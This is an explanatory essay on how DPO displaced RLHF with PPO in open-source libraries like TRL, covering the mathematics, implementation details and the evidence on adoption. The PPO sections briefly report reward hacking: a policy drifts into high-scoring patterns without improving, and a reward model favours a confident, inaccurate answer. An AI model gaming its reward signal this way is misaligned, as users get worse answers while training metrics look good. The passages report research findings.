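# How Direct Preference Optimization Spread Through Open-Source Training Libraries

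## What are preference tuning and training libraries, and what would show that ease drove adoption?

Preference tuning is a stage in making a chat model. Developers take a language model that already writes fluent text and adjust it using judgements about which of its responses are better. Until 2023 the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a second model to score responses and then optimises the first model against those scores. In May 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simpler method, DPO, which pursues the same mathematical goal with one loss function (a number that training tries to lower) and no reinforcement learning. About three months later DPO was part of TRL, a free software library that already offered RLHF, and it later became the usual preference tuning method for open models.

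DPO was easier to run than RLHF, and its inventors reported that it worked at least as well. Either could explain why people adopted it. To separate the two explanations, we need to know roughly what RLHF involves and how much work a library saves its users.

### One prompt through RLHF

The best-known description of the full procedure is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which OpenAI researchers turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

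The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A contractor writes a good response to the career prompt, and training raises the probability the model gives that response, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI did this with about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answers in roughly the right manner, but each demonstration contains only one good response and doesn't show how much worse another would have been. People also tend to find comparing two responses easier than writing an excellent one.

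The SFT model then writes several responses to the career prompt. Suppose one proposes concrete steps, such as a month's exchange with another department, and another offers five versions of "stay positive". A labeller marks the concrete one as chosen and the other as rejected. The prompt and its two marked responses make up a preference pair. In practice, OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is reasonable for a subjective judgment, but another labeller would still have marked many of the pairs the other way round.

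Because of that disagreement, the usual mathematical description of preference is a probability. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the concrete response scores two points more than the platitudes, a labeller picks it about 88% of the time. With equal scores it is a coin toss. Only the gap counts: adding ten points to both responses changes nothing, and the derivation of DPO depends on that.

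Nobody can observe these scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. It starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and it learns by lowering the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

over all the pairs. A reward model that puts the concrete response two points ahead incurs a loss of about 0.13 on this pair; one that puts it two points behind incurs 2.13. The estimate stays rough. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on about 72% of the time, and those of other labellers about 70% of the time.

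In the last stage the model writes fresh responses to the career prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the model towards responses that score well. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets its weight. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the trained model makes a response ten times as probable as the reference model does, the penalty lowers that response's score by about 0.23 points.

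The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained mostly on responses generated by the SFT model, and its scores are reliable only for similar text. Without a penalty, training may drift towards strange responses that score highly but that no labeller ever saw. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since a model trained only to maximise the score could collapse onto a single high-scoring response.

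Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the model that had gone through SFT alone about 73% of the time. They even preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. These results gave anyone building an open chat model in early 2023 good reason to want a preference stage.

### Fixed data or fresh responses

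RLHF with PPO is an online method, in which the model generates new responses during training and learns from their scores. DPO is usually offline. It trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, making each chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. It doesn't generate responses during training or use a separate reward model.

The preference data file matters a good deal for adoption. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, a developer first samples pairs of responses from the SFT model and has people label them, but they note that in practice one would rather reuse public preference datasets. A hobbyist can download such a file far more easily than they can hire forty contractors, as OpenAI did.

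The drawback is that the model then learns from responses it might never have written itself. Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, gives this in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as a leading suspected reason why DPO-like methods may have a lower performance ceiling than online ones. A Google DeepMind paper, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), reports experiments in which online methods clearly outperformed offline ones. Models trained offline were better at telling which of two responses was preferable but worse at writing good ones. DPO can also be used online, however, by applying its loss to pairs that the model has just generated. Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation lists a trainer for this "online DPO" next to the one for PPO.

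### What a training library does

A training library supplies code that developers would otherwise have to write themselves. To run DPO, a program has to load the model, convert the preference pairs into tokens, compute the loss, spread the work over several graphics processors (GPUs) and keep everything within their memory. TRL, short for Transformers Reinforcement Learning, is a training library from Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open models and datasets. It packages each method as a trainer, which the user runs by naming a model, a dataset and some settings. TRL had more than 75 methods by March 2026, when Hugging Face published the announcement *TRL v1.0*.

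Many people use TRL indirectly, through other tools. Axolotl, which runs fine-tuning jobs from a configuration file, and Unsloth, another popular fine-tuning tool, build directly on TRL's trainers. According to Hugging Face, renaming an argument or changing a default in TRL would immediately cause problems in both. LLaMA-Factory is a separate library with a narrower scope, but Hugging Face says it also uses TRL to run PPO, DPO and two of DPO's successors, KTO and ORPO. Once TRL had a working DPO trainer, the tools built on it could offer DPO with little extra work, so it is risky to treat support for DPO in several tools as several independent judgments in its favour.

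Inclusion in TRL cannot fully explain why DPO overtook PPO there, because the library supported PPO first. Hugging Face published guides to RLHF with TRL in March and April 2023, one of them for a single consumer GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. Its guide to DPO followed in August.

### Easy in what sense?

In their abstract, Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO is simple to implement, needs little computation and doesn't need significant hyperparameter tuning (trial and error with settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update). These three claims matter to different people.

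Short code matters most to people who write, maintain or modify a trainer, since someone who calls a finished PPO trainer never has to write PPO. It affects users indirectly, through which trainers the maintainers keep working well. Hugging Face promotes a trainer from "experimental" to "stable" based on how its usage compares with the effort of maintaining it. By mid-2026, the DPO trainer was stable, while the PPO, KTO and ORPO trainers were experimental. The "stable" label is poor evidence of quality, since a method can earn it by being popular or easy to maintain.

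Low compute and memory use matter to people with one rented GPU, but short code does not guarantee either. Lambert points out that a simple implementation of DPO runs the reference model alongside the model being trained, which doubles the memory used. Developers can avoid this by computing the reference model's probabilities beforehand.

Another measure of ease is the number of failed runs before a good one. DPO was not easy in this sense at first. Lambert recalls a brief delay after its release while people worked out that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. If adoption took off only after that, the length of the code can't have been what held people back.

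### Telling the explanations apart

The rival explanation is that people adopted DPO because of its demonstrated superiority. A method has demonstrated superiority if it beat the alternatives in controlled comparisons, with the same starting model, preference data and evaluation, and the results were available when people adopted it. A result from 2024 cannot explain a choice made in 2023. An impressive new model is not enough to demonstrate a method's superiority, because its developers have usually changed the starting model and the data along with the method.

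By this standard, DPO had some evidence in its favour from the start. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and that it matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. But DPO's inventors ran these comparisons themselves, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and "matched" means only that DPO did as well as the existing methods.

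Suppose DPO gives equal quality for half the compute. That could count as ease, because the method takes less compute to run, or as superiority, because it achieves more with the same compute. Both labels fit, but choosing one settles part of the dispute by definition. It seems better to consider such cases separately and ask what evidence remains for each explanation.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. For decades AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but were cumbersome for neural networks, and Hooker doubts that the long popularity of rule-based AI was independent of those languages. To show that DPO won a lottery in her sense, one must show both that it was convenient and that it did not win on merit. Hooker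 concedes that it is hard to model how an idea would have fared with different tools, but DPO is a somewhat better case than most because its rival was available in the same library. DPO fit existing tools at a lower level. Lambert notes that its loss works within the ordinary software for training language models, which already computes the probabilities it needs. This fit can't fully explain DPO's adoption, though, because an earlier direct method, SLiC-HF, also avoided reinforcement learning and never caught on, which Lambert attributes to a mixture of luck and effectiveness.

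The timing of adoption should show whether DPO spread because it was easy to use or because it performed better than other methods. If ease drove adoption, use should rise soon after a working trainer and usable settings became available, even without independent comparisons, and later results should have little effect on it. If better performance drove adoption, use should rise after comparisons favor DPO and slow or fall when they favor other methods.

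Even if developers took up DPO before any independent comparison, the dates alone wouldn't show that ease drove adoption. Developers may have chosen DPO because it was easy, or because someone they trusted had released a good model made with it. The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* first appeared in 1962, gives grounds for both explanations. He lists five attributes that speed an innovation's spread: relative advantage, compatibility with existing habits and needs, low complexity, the chance to try it on a small scale, and visible results. He judges relative advantage by what people perceive rather than by an objective measure, and he includes convenience in it. He also found that most people rely on the word of peers who have already adopted an innovation and seldom on scientific studies. Overbye-Thompson, Hamilton and Siew (2025), in *A diffusion of innovations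 measurement scale*, observe that people can often try new software from home, which makes it even easier to follow a peer's example.

Who adopted DPO is as informative as when they adopted it, because a library's convenience matters most to people without training software of their own. A large laboratory with a working PPO system has already done most of the work that DPO saves. If ease drove adoption, DPO should dominate among users of TRL and Axolotl and be much less common in such laboratories, whereas a method that spread because it gave better models should dominate in both groups. The comparison is imperfect because large laboratories also have more compute and more labellers, and even they may value a method that lets them test new data quickly.

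The hardest test of whether ease drove adoption is a case where a more laborious method gives visibly better results. Developers who care mainly about results should switch to it, while those who care mainly about ease should not. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online method that scores several responses to one prompt against each other, offers something close to this test. Hugging Face describes the field shifting again, toward such methods, on tasks like mathematics and code where a program can check the answer. But GRPO does not need the extra value model that PPO trains, and TRL packaged it too, so it had become much easier to use by the time people adopted it. A move to GRPO in mathematics is also weak evidence of what developers would choose for prompts like a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, because no program can check whether those ideas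 are good.

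## Why was RLHF with PPO hard to reproduce?

In 2020 OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and found that larger models trained this way wrote better summaries. Four years later, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) became the first open reproduction of this improvement with model size. Although TRL already had a PPO trainer, and two of the team, Huang and Tunstall, are also TRL authors, the team wrote its pipeline from scratch.

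They give three reasons why open groups struggled: small choices in the code can determine whether training is stable, answers to open-ended instructions are hard to grade, and each attempt takes a long time. Following a single step of PPO shows why small choices in the code matter so much.

### One PPO step

Given the earlier career prompt, which asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm, the model might write a 200-token response. As it does, the program records the probability the model gave each token. The reward model then takes the prompt and response and returns one score, perhaps 2.0. Huang and colleagues process 512 prompts at a time this way.

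Next the program charges the KL penalty token by token. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big) + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model as it stood when it wrote the response, and $T$ is the last token. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the reference model gave it 0.05, then with $\beta$ at 0.05 the token costs about 0.035. So 199 of the tokens bring in small charges (or small refunds, where the reference model gave the token a higher probability), and the reward model's whole verdict arrives on the last one.

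That leaves a problem of credit. If the response is good because of a suggestion in its second line, PPO should make those tokens more probable and leave the rest alone, but a single score doesn't reveal where the quality lies. The value model supplies an estimate. Before each token it predicts how much reward is still to come, $V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far. The program compares each prediction with the next one:

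$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, or how much better or worse the outcome was than the value model predicted. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is this surprise plus later ones, which are weighted less the further away they are. Huang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 and $\lambda$ to 0.95. If the value model predicted 1.5 just before the last token and the response then scores 2.0, the surprise is 0.5, ignoring the penalty. This adds 0.5 to the last token's advantage and about 0.18 to the advantage of a token twenty places earlier. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the advantage depend more on the value model's predictions and less on the actual rewards, which are noisy.

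Only now do the model's weights change. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If a token had a probability of 0.10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective any further when the advantage is positive, and neither does lowering it below 0.08 when the advantage is negative. This clipping is needed because generating text is slow, so the program reuses each batch (four times, in Huang and colleagues' settings), and after the first pass the model differs slightly from the one that generated the responses. The program also updates the value model to bring its predictions closer to the rewards received. It then discards the responses and generates new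 ones.

### Four models and few warnings

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) points out that a PPO run therefore involves four models: the policy (the model being trained), the value model, the reward model and the reference model. Any of them can go wrong without the program stopping or showing an error.

Zheng and colleagues ran plain PPO on a model with 7 billion parameters. Neither human judges nor GPT-4 found that higher rewards meant better responses, even though the training loss stabilized and the reward kept rising, which are usually good signs in machine learning. The policy had fallen into fixed patterns that scored well. The problem was visible in metrics that people don't always plot: responses had grown uniformly longer, the policy had moved far from the reference model, and its perplexity (roughly, how uncertain it is about each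 next token) had dropped.

A reward model can do well on held-out pairs and still be a poor guide for PPO. In the same experiments, its accuracy on those pairs had almost stopped rising after 200 training steps, yet PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step version. Zheng and colleagues also examined the pairs where the scores departed most from human preferences. One prompt asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish. People preferred an answer that asked for more details, but the reward model gave a higher score to a confident, inaccurate answer that called kleicha a kind of porridge. PPO amplifies errors like this because it trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

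A bad value model is harder to notice because nobody reads its output. It produces misleading advantages, so the update strengthens the wrong tokens while training continues. The reference model only has to stay frozen, but even this can fail. If a user passes the same model object as both policy and reference, their outputs are always identical, so the penalty is always zero and nothing limits how far the policy drifts. In 2024 TRL's maintainers added a check that raises an error in this case.

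Some of the difficulty would remain even if the code had no bugs. In Stanford CRFM's *alpaca farm* (2023), a simulator for testing preference methods, performance improved at first and then degraded as RLHF training continued, as also happens with real human feedback. A developer whose model is getting worse therefore can't tell from the decline alone whether the code has a bug or training has gone on too long.

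Zheng and colleagues tested the known tricks for stabilising PPO one at a time. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made no real difference. Normalising and clipping them kept training stable for a while. Lasting stability came only from penalising the policy, either for moving away from the reference model (a KL penalty) or for narrowing its choices. They recommend the KL penalty because the alternative was very sensitive to its settings and code. They note that Anthropic saw no significant effect with a KL weight of 0.001, whereas the penalty was critical in their own runs at 0.05, so a reader choosing between the two values would have had little guidance.

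They combined the tricks that worked into a version called PPO-max, which stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On prompts testing harmlessness, human judges preferred its English responses 62% of the time and the SFT model's 5% of the time. On helpfulness the margin was much smaller, 44% to 30%. The team released its code, but said that it had aimed for stability more than final performance, and that stability doesn't guarantee a better model.

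### Rebuilding OpenAI's summariser

Huang and colleagues avoided the grading problem by studying summarization instead of open-ended chat. Their task, TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), is named after the short summaries that Reddit users add to the end of long posts. Summaries are quick to generate, and bad ones usually have faults that are easy to identify, such as a missing point or an invented fact.

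Huang and colleagues used the data from OpenAI's original project, with 116,722 posts and human-written summaries for SFT and 92,858 preference pairs for the reward model. They started from three sizes of Pythia, an open model family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. OpenAI had searched for separate learning rates for SFT, reward modelling and PPO, but Huang and colleagues used 0.000003 for all three. They trained everything with four random seeds, which control the randomness in a run, and published the failures along with the successes. Each PPO run used a million responses, so it went through the posts more than eight times.

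GPT-3.5 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones and preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries nearly 80% of the time. Win rates rose with model size, as OpenAI had reported. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model, but they are about two and five times as large, so this result is better evidence that the pipeline works than that it improves on OpenAI's method.

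Part of the gain may come from length. PPO's summaries were generally longer than the SFT model's, and the win rate rose with length, which could mean that longer summaries are better or that GPT-3.5's judgments are biased toward them. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, PPO still did better than SFT at every length. They also trained DPO on the same pairs as the ordinary reward model, in the same order, and it was less accurate than the reward model at telling chosen summaries from rejected ones, for all three model sizes and all four seeds. This accuracy measures how well a model ranks summaries, so it doesn't show which method writes better ones.

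Two runs with the smallest model went badly wrong, even though they earned a higher reward than the other runs of that model, even after the KL penalty. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time, and Huang and colleagues found whole sentences with the spaces removed. The code, data and settings were the same as in the good runs, so a group that could afford only one attempt might have got this result and given up on PPO, or looked for a bug that wasn't there.

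### Details that decide a run

The paper lists 25 implementation details. Several look too minor to mention, which is partly why they caused trouble.

A language model marks the end of a text with a special end token. Programs that process many texts together also add filler to make them the same length, and they often use the end token as the filler. Because training ignores filler, it also ignores the real end tokens, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues use a separate token for filler.

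**Scoring unfinished summaries.** The reward model learns only from the score it produces at the end token, so its scores at other tokens are meaningless. In one summary ending with "leave me alone?", the score was 0.65 at the end token and −3.93 three tokens earlier. A summary that hits the length limit has no end token and therefore no valid score, but the program still reads one off. Huang and colleagues replace that score with a fixed −1, which also encourages the summarization model to finish within the limit.

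**Switching off dropout.** Many networks are trained with dropout, which disables random parts of the network so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one part. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a slightly different probability each time. On the first pass over a batch, the ratio $\rho_t$ should be exactly 1 because the model hasn't been updated yet. Dropout shifts it away from 1, so PPO responds to noise. The same variation makes the KL penalty unreliable.

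Huang and colleagues initialize the value model with a copy of the reward model, which has already been trained to score summaries. A value model trained from scratch produces poor advantage estimates early on, and the policy can drift before they improve.

Models usually sample text at a chosen temperature, a number that divides their raw outputs before these become probabilities. When the program later computes the probabilities of the sampled tokens, it has to divide by the same number. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reports that in an informal test without this division, the policy moved away from the reference model faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

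That earlier article reproduced OpenAI's first RLHF code, from 2019, and even finding a baseline for comparison was hard. Part of OpenAI's dataset was lost or corrupted. The code depended on an outdated version of TensorFlow that couldn't use newer GPUs, and it ran out of memory on smaller ones. It worked only on a machine with eight 32 GB V100 GPUs, which only one cloud provider offered. Once Hugging Face had it running, the new code reproduced the old learning curves almost exactly.

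The published papers were not enough to reproduce the results without the code. OpenAI's 2020 paper left out a square root in its formula for the reward model's starting weights, and readers can catch the mistake only because the code has the correct formula. The paper also reports a million training responses for a dataset of fewer than 117,000 posts, and Huang and colleagues had to guess that OpenAI reshuffled the posts and reused them.

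The recipes also partly conflict. Zheng and colleagues normalise the rewards as part of PPO-max. Huang and colleagues tried a similar step and got shorter summaries with a lower win rate, though most of the difference disappeared when they compared summaries of equal length. Zheng and colleagues also found that PPO reached similar results whether the value model began as a copy of the reward model or of the SFT model, but that training the value model alone first helped. Both teams may be right about their own set-ups, since one worked mainly with Chinese dialogue and the other with English summaries. A developer with a third task would probably have to test the choices again.

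### What open groups had before DPO

By the time DPO appeared, PPO implementations were widely available. Hugging Face described TRL as covering SFT, reward modeling and PPO. Its April 2023 guide to *StackLlama* used questions and answers from StackExchange because collecting human feedback is complex and expensive. Hugging Face released the finished model and the whole training pipeline. In the same month, Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat, which also handled all three stages.

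The other main option was CarperAI's trlX. Louis Castricato, one of its creators, described its history in early 2024 in Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*. He said that TRL was abandoned and very buggy when he first wanted to try RLHF on language models. He and a colleague copied it, intending only to add support for larger machines and contribute the changes back, but they ended up rewriting it. They designed trlX for companies with perhaps a thousand GPUs and their own engineers. After ChatGPT came out, interest in trlX surged, and many of the people asking for help were bloggers with models of 400 million parameters.

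At the largest scale, 70 to 100 billion parameters, CarperAI typically used about 100 GPUs, and Castricato remembered needing an "insane" number of tricks to make PPO work at all. The software was also a problem, because PPO alternates between generating text and updating weights, and the fastest system for each job was different. The program had to keep copying the changing model from one system to the other, and Castricato said CarperAI never found a very effective solution.

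He advised people using PPO to start as many runs as possible and stop the bad ones early. Someone who launches 300 and kills 99% of them has three left that may be promising. He thought OpenAI probably relied heavily on this, though he was guessing. He concluded that PPO "just doesn't make sense for random hackers". Lambert, who conducted the interview, had described a very different experience with DPO a few months earlier in Interconnects' *RLHF progress*. His team copied its settings from another DPO model, and its first 70B run to converge also gave strong results. This is only an anecdote, and the other model's developers had already searched for good settings, but PPO offered few recipes that anyone could copy so directly.

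TRL's PPO trainer in 2023 was also a weak version of the method. According to Hugging Face's *Trainer*, the documentation for version 0.5.0, it expected a policy with a value head, a small extra layer that turns the policy's internal state into a prediction of future reward. The policy and the value model therefore shared nearly all their weights. Sharing saves the memory of a full extra model, which matters because Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* puts the minimum for training even a 7B model at 70 gigabytes. But each correction to the value estimates also changes the layers that generate text. Sharing also rules out the approach of Huang and colleagues, who start the value model as a separate copy of the reward model. Interconnects noted in November 2023 that many successful industry recipes used an entirely separate value model.

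TRL's trainer followed OpenAI's 2019 work, which also used a value head. Hugging Face's reproduction of that work shows that this design can succeed on small models and simple tasks such as controlling sentiment. By 2020, OpenAI had switched to a value model initialized from the reward model, but TRL's users were still using the value-head design three years later.

The trainer also left users to write the loop that generated responses, ran the reward model and passed the scores back. It had 34 settings, though some only affected things like logging. The default learning rate was about three times the one Huang and colleagues later used and twenty times the one in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. The best rate depends on the model and how much of it the user trains, so the default wasn't necessarily wrong, but users who kept it had no particular reason to expect a stable run.

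### What PPO's head start says about libraries

TRL, trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat all offered PPO before DPO existed. TRL's documentation for version 0.5.0 listed the PPO and DPO trainers on the same page, so availability didn't set the two methods apart.

The history of trlX suggests that including a method in a library has some effect on its use. The trlX developers added an offline method called ILQL (implicit language Q-learning) before most people had heard of it, and Castricato believed that this was the main reason anyone used it. He doubted that it had many users in the open-source community outside trlX. He also thought that ILQL would have taken DPO's place if it had come out a week after ChatGPT, but this is impossible to check, and he had backed the method himself. Still, the case fits PPO's, since most people may not adopt a method even when a library includes it.

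I would be cautious about inferring from this that a good PPO trainer would have failed too, because TRL's was hard to run and used a design that many successful teams had dropped. Teams also needed preference data, which no trainer could supply. Interconnects estimated that data broad enough for a general reward model would cost on the order of millions of dollars.

PPO's difficulty also made it hard to tell whether DPO was a better method or just an easier one. Suppose a developer in late 2023 tried both trainers in TRL and found that DPO gave the better model. That would be a sensible reason to choose DPO, but the developer would have compared it with only one PPO implementation, run with whatever reward model and settings they could manage. Later studies in which carefully tuned PPO beat DPO suggest that such a test could easily mislead. Some of the advantage that early users saw in DPO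 may have come from the difficulty of getting PPO to work well.

### Has PPO become easier?

RLHF with PPO has become easier to reproduce in some ways. Anyone can now download Huang and colleagues' code, models and training logs, and compare a new run with theirs step by step. Newer libraries such as OpenRLHF included the known implementation details from the start. In 2024 TRL's maintainers replaced the old PPO trainer with a new one, PPOv2Trainer. They said they did this for consistency with the library's other trainers, so the change is not in itself evidence that PPO's results had improved.

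PPO's computing demands have been harder to reduce. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes PPO as using more resources in exchange for stability, since every update needs newly generated responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) still counts PPO as an important baseline for open projects, and lists repeated sampling and the value model among its computational demands. The most thoroughly documented open recipe is for summarising Reddit posts. It helps developers avoid many mistakes on other tasks, but they still need a trustworthy reward model for those tasks, and they can't tell from a rising reward curve whether the responses are getting better.

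RLHF has become easier to reproduce in large part because the algorithm changed. GRPO has no value model, so nobody has to decide how to initialize one or whether it should share the policy's weights. Where a program can check the answers, the reward model is also unnecessary, which leaves only the policy and reference model of PPO's four models.

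## What makes DPO easy to implement, and what does the short code hide?

DPO's loss takes only four lines of code because Rafailov and colleagues first solved the RLHF objective algebraically, then rearranged the solution until it contained only quantities that an ordinary training program can compute.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss

The first step is to find the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. For a given reward function $r$ and penalty weight $\beta$, it is

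$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by $Z(x)$, the partition function, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and two responses are equally probable under the reference model, but one has a reward 0.2 higher, the best policy makes that response about 7.4 times as probable as the other.

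The proof is short. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average over the policy's own responses of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{w(x,y)}, \qquad w(x,y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The weights $w$ don't sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing them by $Z(x)$ turns them into a probability distribution, $\pi^*$, and changes the objective only by an amount that doesn't depend on the policy. The average is then the KL divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$. This is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

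Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work. It is hard to use on its own because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{901}$ possible 200-token responses.

The second step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\ell^*(x,y)$ is the log-ratio, the logarithm of $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. If we know the best policy for a reward function, we can read the reward off it, apart from the $Z(x)$ term. A language model and its reference model therefore contain an implicit reward model.

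In the third step, this expression replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same number for each and cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell^*(x,y_1) - \beta\,\ell^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

The sum that nobody could compute has gone. The last step puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the preference pairs, just as one would fit a reward model. With the log-ratios written out, the loss is

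$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that every reward function has an equivalent that can be written this way, differing from the original only by an amount that depends on the prompt. This establishes which preferences a DPO model can represent, but a model trained on a limited set of pairs may still end up far from $\pi^*$.

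### The four lines

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, a lecture on DPO, shows the calculation in four lines. With shorter variable names, they are:

```python
policy_gap = policy_chosen - policy_rejected
reference_gap = reference_chosen - reference_rejected
margin = policy_gap - reference_gap
loss = -logsigmoid(beta * margin)
```

The first two lines use four log-probabilities, one for each response under each model. A response's log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. It is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the response.

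Before these lines run, the program has to leave the prompt's tokens out of the sums and shorten examples that are too long. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL version 0.7.10, describes a trainer that processes the chosen and rejected responses in one pass, for speed, and turns dropout off by default. The current trainer keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of a sequence unless the user changes the limit. If two long responses differ mainly in their endings, truncation can remove the difference that the labeller saw.

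### One pair, two outcomes

In the earlier career prompt, the concrete response is chosen and the platitudes are rejected. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −48, so it is about seven times as likely to write the platitudes. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The table compares this starting point with two states the model might reach later, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

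| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −50 | −48 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Outcome A | −47 | −52 | 7 | 0.40 |
| Outcome B | −53 | −58 | 7 | 0.40 |

In outcome A, the chosen response becomes about 20 times as probable as it was at the start, and the rejected one becomes much less probable. In outcome B, the chosen response falls to about a twentieth of its starting probability, but the rejected one falls even further. The loss is the same in both outcomes because it depends only on the margin between the two responses.

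The size of the next update doesn't separate the two outcomes either. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \cdot \text{margin})\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta \cdot \text{margin})$ is 0.5 at the start and about 0.33 in both outcomes, so a pair has less influence once the model ranks it well. Rafailov and colleagues found that some such weighting matters. They tried a simpler loss that raises the chosen log-probability and lowers the rejected one without it, and the model repeated the word "when" over and over when given a Reddit post about a relationship to summarise.

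The chosen response can lose probability during training, even though every update includes a push to raise it. Both responses depend on the same weights, so lowering the rejected response's probability can also lower the chosen one's.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call outcome B likelihood displacement, meaning that the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training along with the loss. The lost probability must go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if that probability goes to equally good responses, such as the same career advice in other words, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

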